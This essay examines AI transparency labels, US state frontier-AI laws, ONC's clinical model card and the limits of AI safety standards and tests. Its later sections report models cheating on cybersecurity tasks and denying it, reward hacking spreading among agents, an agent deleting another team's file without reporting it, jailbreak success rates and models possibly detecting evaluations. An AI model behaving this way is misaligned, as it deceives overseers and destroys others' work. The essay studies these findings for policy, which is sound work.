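Everyone who receives a picture may also receive whatever is in its manifest, so choosing the fields also means choosing what becomes public. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code recommends additional metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data. That is a reasonable default because a record of who asked for an image might help the police trace a fraudster, but it could also help a government find the person who made a cartoon of its president.

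Article 50 places its duties on the providers and users of AI systems, so it doesn't cover a social network that only hosts the town hall picture. California has tried to close this gap with a 2025 amendment to its AI Transparency Act. The original 2024 act requires large providers to embed their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and to offer the public a free detection tool. From January 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to look for provenance data in widely adopted formats, to show users what they find and, as far as is technically feasible, to avoid knowingly removing it.

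China's rules are more detailed. Since September 2025 they have required both visible labels and hidden metadata, and platforms have had to check uploads for the metadata and label any content that carries it. A compulsory national standard also requires the lettering on an image to be at least 5% of the image's shortest side, so an inspector could check the visible label largely by measuring it.

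### Do people notice the labels?

Even a perfectly preserved mark is useless if people ignore it. Muhammad Irfan, a computing lecturer, argues in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* (2026) that people will stop noticing AI labels once the labels are everywhere. He points out that YouTube often puts its notice in the expanded description, which many viewers never open. He also worries that labeling some pictures could lead people to assume, wrongly, that someone has checked the unlabeled ones.

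Irfan's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of notice. A review of research on misinformation warnings found that they generally work, although their design matters. Cookie banners are less encouraging, because many people have learned to click "accept" on every site. Either pattern could apply to AI labels, which differ from misinformation warnings in that "AI-generated" doesn't mean "false".

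He would like regulators to require independent tests of whether people understand the labels, with published results. Suppose researchers show 200 people a social media feed in which some pictures have labels. If 150 of them can explain what the label means, the comprehension rate is 75%. If 60 think someone has verified the unlabelled pictures, the false reassurance rate is 30%. He would also check whether labels work with screen readers and for people with poor sight, and repeat the tests whenever a platform redesigns its feed.

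These measures would be clearly better than checking that a label exists somewhere. A standards body could specify the questions and how to choose the participants. But somebody would also have to decide whether a 30% false reassurance rate is acceptable, and a platform that earns money from attention has little reason to choose a strict limit.

### What frontier developers have to publish

A whole AI model is much harder to describe than one picture. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's law and the first duties under Illinois's take effect in January 2027, but Illinois gives developers until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks.

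The three laws agree closely on whom they cover. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and in Illinois the total explicitly includes later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model providing expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

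Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports. The framework describes how the company sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. Each transparency report covers a particular model, and the developer must publish it before releasing the model or a substantially modified version.

All frontier developers must state in the transparency report the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and restrictions, and how to contact the developer. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Readers can easily compare release dates and languages across models, but risk assessments are harder to compare because each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds.

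Suppose two companies test whether their models can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, and each model succeeds in 10% of attempts. The first company allows one try per task and reports a success rate of about 10%. The second allows ten tries and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, its model will solve about 65% of the tasks (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The second company looks far more reckless, although the models are equally capable and its test is arguably closer to what a determined criminal would do.

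Some companies will describe their tests fully enough for an expert to spot this, but others may publish only a conclusion, such as "the model does not provide significant help". Readers can't compare two such conclusions unless the companies mean the same thing by "significant".

According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois requires large developers to publish their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, a requirement the firm doesn't list for California or New York. This will help researchers collect the reports, but it doesn't by itself make them comparable. One developer could record biological risk as 0.3 and another as "medium", in fields with different names. A computer could read both files, but it couldn't compare them without a shared list of fields, with a definition and a test for each.

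Voluntary reporting before these laws was very uneven. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores AI companies on what they publish, gave IBM 95 points out of 100 in 2025 and gave xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The scores don't measure how safe the companies' models are, but they do suggest that companies make very different choices about what to disclose when nobody specifies what they must report.

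The state laws cover updates in more detail. Large developers in Illinois must review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They must also publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model. The meaning of that phrase matters because developers adjust their models all the time. Changing the tone of the answers probably doesn't need a new risk assessment, but removing a filter on questions about pathogens probably does, even though removing the filter may take an engineer less work.

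Incident reports have their own deadlines. New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but all three shorten this to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk. A developer with a single reporting system will probably have to build it to meet the shortest deadline.

Illinois requires some information to go to the authorities but not to the public. Large developers must send a state agency quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. These summaries are useful because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside can use it, and a developer may write more frankly if competitors won't read them.

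A developer can quietly change a document on its own website, and readers can't prove the change without an earlier copy. The developer could sign and date each version, as an image generator does with a picture, and link it to the previous one. Readers could then verify what the developer had published and when, even if they doubted its tests.

These laws can already draw on technical standards. Illinois requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national, international and industry consensus best practices. If a respected body published a common reporting template, developers would have to explain how they use it or leave an obvious omission. The risk manifest that Wasi and colleagues proposed could supply some of the template's structure, but not the metrics for dangerous abilities that readers of these reports most want to compare.

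### The label for clinical AI

The US has had a more detailed label for AI in hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so most vendors want it. Since January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, which ONC calls source attributes.

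ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists these attributes under nine headings. It lets developers state that some of the information isn't available.

| Heading | Attributes | Which may be unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | None |
| Intended use, patients and users | 4 | None |
| Known risks and uses to avoid | 2 | None |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | None |
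| Process for ensuring fairness | 2 | None |
| External validation process | 4 | All |
| Measures of performance | 5 | 3: validity and fairness in outside data, and effects on patients |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | 2: validity and fairness in local data |
| Updates and corrections | 2 | All |

A developer can therefore leave 11 of the 31 attributes unanswered, including every test result from outside its own data. This allows for new tools that may not have outside results yet, but these are the results a hospital most needs. TechTarget reported that a meta-analysis found tools from Epic, which had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, performed only modestly in real use, with a risk of false alarms and missed cases.

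The label also requires measures of "validity" and "fairness" without choosing a metric for either, so both makers of the sepsis alerts could report 95% accuracy and comply. None of the 31 attributes is a version number or a release date, although the information has to be up to date. CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024), from a coalition of health systems and technology companies, has spaces for both. These details would help a hospital that sees more false alarms in March than in February find out whether the developer changed the tool in between.

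ONC does better on access. The software must show the attributes in plain language to a limited group of identified users, who can also change attributes or add new ones. This lets a hospital record how a tool performs on its own patients. But outside researchers have no right to see the attributes, so they can't easily compare products across the country.

### Did anyone read it?

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement. It argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and said there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one.

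The California Department of Justice disputed this in its letter. An inquiry it began in 2022 had found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and generally knew little about how vendors had built them. The letter also cited a 2025 CHAI survey, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important, and noted that 36 health systems were using CHAI's model cards.

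This is good evidence that hospitals want such information, but weaker evidence that they used the federal label. People who join a coalition for responsible health AI are likely to say that transparency matters, and CHAI's card is a separate document. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online handbook, gives more direct evidence, saying that the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt the model card format. Duke University's health innovation institute also revised its own label to fit the 31 attributes, as its *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes.

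ONC's point about public evidence is also weak because only selected users can open the attributes inside hospitals' software, so the public would rarely hear about their use. ONC could have asked vendors for usage logs or surveyed hospital purchasing teams before concluding that nobody was interested.

How much a label is used also depends on which users are counted. Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* that the label was mainly for the people who buy and audit tools. A nurse with a deteriorating patient won't read about the training data, but a purchasing committee might, and it needs to read the label only once for the information to affect every patient on the ward.

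Some hospitals have no such committee, or have one that checks little. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites survey data in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. This partly supports ONC, since a hospital that never evaluates its tools is unlikely to study a label. But it also means many hospitals depend on what the vendor tells them.

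ONC finalised the removal of the model card on 26 October 2026, and the change takes effect on 28 December. The rule also removes the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria but dropped only 14, so it was willing to change its mind on other points. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that ONC kept basic requirements for privacy, security and usability. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the model card cost.

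Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the label. ONC accepted that transparency has value but said that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination. But many tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review, and Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the discrimination rule remains for those tools.

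Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their contracts. A large university hospital can probably insist on them, but a small rural one has much less bargaining power and may have nobody on staff who knows what to ask for. Vendors may also end up answering a slightly different questionnaire for each customer, duplication that a standard prevents.

ONC is still interested in standards in general. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), it says it wants to build on FHIR, a format for exchanging health records, and to allow combinations with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol. These standards will help an AI tool fetch a patient's blood results, but the hospital won't learn from them how often the tool misses sepsis.

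### Which parts need a law

Standards bodies do well on questions where everyone gains from using the same answer, such as how to number versions, sign a file or write a date. C2PA settled these questions for images without waiting for a legislature.

Technical standards can also settle many definitions. *SMART*, a proposed template for documenting clinical AI, identifies patient groups with codes from a shared medical vocabulary. Its sample card describes a tool for adults aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis of chronic obstructive lung disease, and gives the code for the disease. Two hospitals can therefore select the same kind of patients from their own records and check the developer's figures. Craige suggested that the federal attributes should have been machine-readable, with version numbers and a standard connection for retrieving them, which would have had a similar benefit.

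Measurement methods are suitable for a standard once experts broadly agree on what a good test is. Such agreement is realistic for a sepsis alert, because the alert can be checked against whether the patient turned out to have sepsis, although doctors still need to agree on how to diagnose it. Agreement is harder for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, because nobody can run the real experiment. If a committee fixed a single method too early, the resulting reports might be comparable but uninformative.

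Legislators need to decide which fields to require whenever an honest answer could cost the company money, as with a failed safety test or a poor score from an outside hospital. They should also say when "not available" is an acceptable answer. Allowing it only for the first year after release, for example, would give the developer of a new clinical tool time to collect outside results without letting the field stay empty forever.

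Rules on who gets access also belong in law, because legitimate interests conflict. A company wants to protect its trade secrets, a researcher wants to check the company's claims, and the public benefits from keeping some details of dangerous tests away from criminals. A standard can support those rules by putting public and confidential fields in separate parts of a file, but it has no authority to decide who sees the confidential part.

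The update trigger is easier to divide between engineers and the state. Engineers can define what counts as a new version and have software record it automatically. The state has to decide whether it needs to hear about an incident within 72 hours or 15 days, because that depends on what it plans to do with the information. The law is also the only way to reach companies that merely pass a disclosure on, such as the social network that removed the town hall picture's manifest.

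Fields written into binding rules can still be removed. The federal label for clinical AI will have lasted just under two years when it ends on 28 December. CHAI's and Duke's templates will remain available after that, but vendors won't have to fill them in.

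## Whether safety can be written as a standard

With a disclosure standard, a hospital can learn how often each sepsis alert tool misses a case. A safety standard must also set a limit on missed cases, and it needs a test that predicts how the tool will perform on a real ward. For AI, standards bodies have mostly resorted to management-system standards, which let each company decide how well its systems must behave.

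### What a management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, has a similar structure to ISO's older standards for quality and information security. A company's leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks of the AI systems the company makes or uses, decide what to do about each risk, and separately assess how the systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and information for users, and the company must justify leaving any out. The company then audits itself, reports the results to its managers, fixes the problems it finds and repeats the process.

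The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose two firms sell software that screens job applicants. The first decides that its tool may wrongly reject up to 10% of qualified applicants, tests it, and measures 9%. The second sets its limit at 2% and measures 3%. An auditor could find the first firm's records in order and question the second about its missed target, even though the second firm's tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants at a third of the rate.

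The European quality-management standard for AI providers, developed as prEN 18286, deals more directly with the product. It puts into practice Article 17 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of high-risk systems. A provider needs a written strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for controlling design and data, and tests before, during and after development. Once the system is on sale, the provider must monitor it and report serious incidents to the authorities. The standard covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO 42001 starts from the organisation's own objectives.

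The European standard still doesn't set a pass mark. The Act requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose, so the provider of a screening tool chooses its own threshold. A certificate would show that the provider set a threshold, that someone checked the tool against it, and that the provider has a procedure for when the tool fails. Anyone who wants to know the failure rate has to look at the test results. Article 17 also doesn't cover general-purpose models that nobody has built into a high-risk system, which leaves out much of what frontier developers do.

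Process standards are still worth having. A company that logs incidents and requires someone to read the log will find faults that testing before release did not reveal, and investigators will need those records after an accident.

### Three thousand clean runs

A performance standard would limit the failure rate directly. Suppose a regulator wants a customer-service agent to leak another customer's data in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. A laboratory runs *n* test conversations and sees no leaks. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The laboratory can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of

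(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean conversations the true rate could still be 1%, and it takes about 3,000 to lower the bound to 0.1%.

A single leak makes the test longer.

| Leaks seen | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
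|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 | about 47,500 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |

To pass reliably, a product has to be much better than the limit. An agent with a true leak rate of 0.05%, half the regulator's limit, will get through 3,000 conversations without a leak only 22% of the time. Its maker would do better with a longer test that allows a few failures, but the standard would have to offer one.

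Companies can also get a clean result by testing repeatedly. An agent whose true rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of a clean result. If its maker tests 20 slightly different versions with that same rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a clean result (1 − 0.95²⁰). A standard therefore has to require companies to report every attempt, including abandoned ones.

A test result also depends on how many failures the grader notices. If the grader misses half of the leaks, 3,000 apparently clean conversations support an upper bound on the leak rate of only 0.2%. Missed failures matter most for reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's automatic checks while violating its intent. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting it. The paper proposes planting detectable shortcuts in coding tasks,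 so that software automatically registers when an agent takes one. This method may still miss an agent that finds a shortcut nobody planted.

Running 3,000 short conversations with a software system costs little. The cost rises quickly if each run is a long engineering project or an expert has to read every transcript. If the harm is serious enough that one case in a million is too many, the laboratory needs three million runs without a failure.

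### Where the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent and that the test conversations resemble real ones, but neither assumption holds very well for AI models.

When a buckle fails on one car seat, the seat next to it on the production line may be fine. Copies of an AI model all have the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), so they have the same faults. Suppose the laboratory reaches 3,000 runs by using 600 prompts five times each. With *m* repeats of each prompt and a correlation of *ρ* between the repeats, the effective number of independent runs is

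*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If the agent always reacts to a given prompt in the same way, *ρ* is 1 and the laboratory's runs are equivalent to 600 independent ones, which support a bound of 0.5%. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are equivalent to 1,000, and the bound is 0.3%.

AI agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A laboratory that tests one agent at a time would miss this effect, however many runs it does.

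Test conversations also differ from real ones because some real users try to make the system fail. Car seat standards don't have to account for this, since crashes aren't aimed at a seat's weakest point. In November 2026 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to break the safeguards of 24 models. Attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at the lower rate, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If that person then posts the successful prompt online, the success rate for everyone else could rise to nearly 100% until the developer fixes the problem.

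A more awkward problem is that models may recognise a test. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model could do something similar without being programmed to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating or training them. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, even 30,000 clean runs will not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

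Models also cheat on the tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 such tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 records audited. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. Explicit warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning.

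Cheating of this kind makes a model look more capable than it is. If a law barred models that scored above a certain level on a hacking test, it might bar some only because they had looked up the answers. A regulator could accept that error because it is on the side of caution. But a model that hides an ability, or behaves better than usual because it detects that it is being tested, looks safer than it is, and the score alone won't reveal this.

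### What Gray Swan's tracker can compare

Comparable tests can still show a lot. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks in 78 reports on individual models. One outside team writes the tasks and gives every model in a benchmark the same ones, so readers don't have to check whether developers allowed different numbers of tries.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of reward hacking that puts agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

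| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, and it should matter to a company choosing an agent to manage its files. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned ISO 42001 certification, but a customer can't learn from the certificate that Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

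The smaller gaps are less informative. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to Gemini 4 Neon's score. The score is an average over only 25 scenarios, so replacing one in which a model never cheats with one in which it always does would raise the score by four points. Running each scenario more times wouldn't make the score less sensitive to the choice of scenarios. A standard with a 5% limit would also have to specify whether the limit applies to the score itself, which Opus 5.5 would pass, or to the top of the interval, which it would fail.

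An average also gives every cheat the same weight, whether the agent tampered with a score or destroyed a colleague's work. The ranking of models also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models did much better at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. A single safety grade would need to weight these hazards, and choosing those weights is partly a political decision.

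Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This is sensible, but outsiders can't easily judge whether the scenarios are realistic, and such secrecy would be awkward in a European harmonised standard, which the public has a right to read. One solution is to follow exam boards, which publish the syllabus, the marking rules and some old papers but keep the next paper secret.

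The company funds its own public evaluations, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, and sells private evaluations to AI developers. It hopes the tracker will help developers set shared safety standards, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). So far it has ranked models without saying what score would be good enough.

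### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI wants developers to agree on a limit on how capable a model may become. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, argued for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross a certain level until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in an essay proposing a series of limits, each of which developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards (covered by The Next Web in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

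A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that really came next at position *i*. Over a text of *N* tokens,

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to the three tokens of a text, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.92 and the perplexity is about 2.5. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions, so a limit on capability sets a minimum loss.

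GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's own test text was about 0.99. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss also avoids some of the problems with testing agents. The evaluator scores the probabilities the model assigns to existing text, so the model has no task to cheat on, and even a short document supplies thousands of predictions.

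Turning loss into a standard would still take a lot of work, starting with the choice of text to measure it on. OpenAI uses a fixed set of its own private code, and Anthropic also uses its own code. One company's tidy programs may be easier to predict than another's messy ones, so the two curves aren't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

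Tokenisation, the way a model cuts text into tokens, matters just as much. Suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 characters equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 200 for each. The first model cuts the file into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80. The second cuts it into 320 and has a loss of about 0.63. With a floor of 0.70, the first developer could carry on and the second would have to stop, although the models are equally good. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would put Anthropic at this disadvantage. Several OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. The arithmetic is easy, since dividing by characters instead of tokens gives 0.2 for both models, but the rule has to include that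 adjustment.

A standard would also have to deal with contamination, which happens when the test text, or something very like it, gets into the training data. The model then predicts the text from memory and its loss falls. On most benchmarks this improves the developer's results. Here it would bring the model closer to the limit, so a company that wanted more room would be tempted to keep anything resembling the test text out of training. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely affecting the abilities people care about. Davidmanheim answered that most other plausible measures are easier to game. Having a neutral laboratory choose fresh text after training would remove much of the problem, but it would give outsiders access to very valuable models.

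Small differences in how laboratories measure loss still matter, even though loss is now falling quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A discrepancy of 0.02 between two laboratories' methods, which a difference in file formats could cause, was equal to almost a year of progress at the old pace and is equal to about seven weeks at the new one.

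### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them: loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it by altering how they train or how they format the test, and a limit could push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

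Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, comes after the training stage that perplexity measures. It has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal index of capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
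| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model on this index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The index is Anthropic's, so it isn't neutral evidence, but few people on either side dispute that training after the first stage matters.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among models with the same perplexity whose weights anyone can download, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). On that estimate, a limit on perplexity would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure transfers neatly to the leading companies, and it could well overstate how much a limit would slow progress, since developers who couldn't improve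 the first stage would put more effort into the second.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This covers more of what people worry about but takes more work, because each measure needs its own agreed test. A model that can evade monitoring might also not show that ability when tested.

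Both sides would also have to define the milestone that lets developers move past a limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A standard might require such a monitor to catch 99.9% of bad behaviour. To show that it does, evaluators would need about 3,000 realistic examples, and the monitor would have to catch them all. Evaluators would have to invent most of these examples, and a monitor that catches invented cases may do worse on real ones.

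### What evaluators have agreed on

Official bodies have concentrated on how to run and report tests. In July 2025 the US standards institute NIST published an outline for a standard on testing AI, which it planned to develop with public comments and then pass to a private standards body. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models. The guide covers choosing a benchmark that fits the evaluator's question, running it, and reporting the results. The UK's AI Security Institute has shared its testing software, Inspect, so that other teams can run the same test in the same way.

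These details change results. NIST audited records from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and found cheating in 0.3% of them. Kouremetis later found it in 37.1% of passes. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of all records, the second is a share of successes, and the audits covered different sets of runs. If auditors agreed on a definition of cheating and a denominator, readers could tell how much of the gap is real.

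Industry groups have gone further in some areas. MLCommons, a consortium that runs benchmarks for computer hardware, also grades chatbots with a test called AILuminate, and reserves its top grade for systems that give an unacceptable answer less than 0.1% of the time. The test has 12,000 hidden prompts, which by the same statistics as before is enough to support such a claim if no more than six answers fail. But AI judges mark the answers, and a judge that wrongly fails even one good answer in 200 would produce about 60 false failures, so at these rates the judge has to be more reliable than the system it is judging.

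The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has described methods for testing models' most dangerous abilities. For biological weapons, for example, evaluators can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with access to a model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. This comes much closer than a multiple-choice test to measuring whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but it is slow, and the samples are bound to be small. If 8 of 40 people succeed with the model and 4 of 40 without it, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points worse with the model to 25 points better, which is too wide for a regulator to base much on.

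Another new document, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It was written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, and requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to meet this requirement, discloses that 32% of the non-profit's revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1 overlooks recent employment and pending job offers. Like ISO 42001, AEF-1 sets rules for an organisation but does not establish whether the organisation's tests are any good.

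### Standardise now, or wait?

Some people think AI safety testing is too immature to put in a standard. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has warned that capability evaluations aren't on track to play the role people expect of them. Companies have promised to take safety measures once their models pass certain thresholds. If the evaluations are poor, those promises aren't worth much, and a standard would give the evaluations official approval.

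Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, was once the usual way to compare language models. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without having been trained on the answers, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A law that named MMLU would now require a score that is no longer useful for comparing new models.

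The EU's old carbon dioxide test for new cars shows what happens when a weak test stays in force. It used a gentle laboratory driving cycle, and manufacturers learned to do well on it. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% by the mid-2010s. The EU did not begin to replace the cycle until 2017. AI developers can adapt to a test much faster than carmakers can redesign an engine.

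The case for starting now is that people find the flaws in a test by using it together. OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. Within two weeks of OpenAI publishing its results, outsiders had raised concerns about the change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the small test set and the missing reinforcement learning, and a rival had released a comparable curve. Similarly, researchers auditing for cheating could find it only because many teams were running public tasks and keeping records. If everyone waits for a mature test and keeps their methods private, one seems unlikely to develop.

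Both arguments are good, and they apply to different parts of a standard. The questions and pass marks go out of date, but rules for reporting the number of runs, the retries, the margin of error and the reliability of the judge would have been as useful for MMLU in 2020 as they are for agents today. Standards bodies could settle most of these rules now. The questions belong in a separate collection that a laboratory renews regularly, with an expiry date for each version.

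Pass marks are realistic for narrow tools whose results people can check, such as a sepsis alert, once legislators have decided how many missed cases are tolerable. For frontier models, there is a statistical reason to treat failures and passes differently. One confirmed case of a model helping a tester with a dangerous pathogen proves that it can happen, but even 3,000 refusals don't rule it out. A law could therefore forbid release after certain failures without accepting a clean result as proof of safety. The EU's presumption of conformity relies on clean results, which is reasonable for toys, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

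## Which approach keeps pace with the technology

Supporters of standards often argue that AI changes too quickly for legislation, and Moure and colleagues claim that protocols adapt far faster than laws do. But "faster" could refer to the time it takes to write a first version, to revise it, or to require companies to comply. The distinction matters because a protocol can be published within months without ever becoming binding.

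The EU is a good place to test the claim because it has been writing both a law and standards for the same AI systems.

### Forty-one months to the first standard

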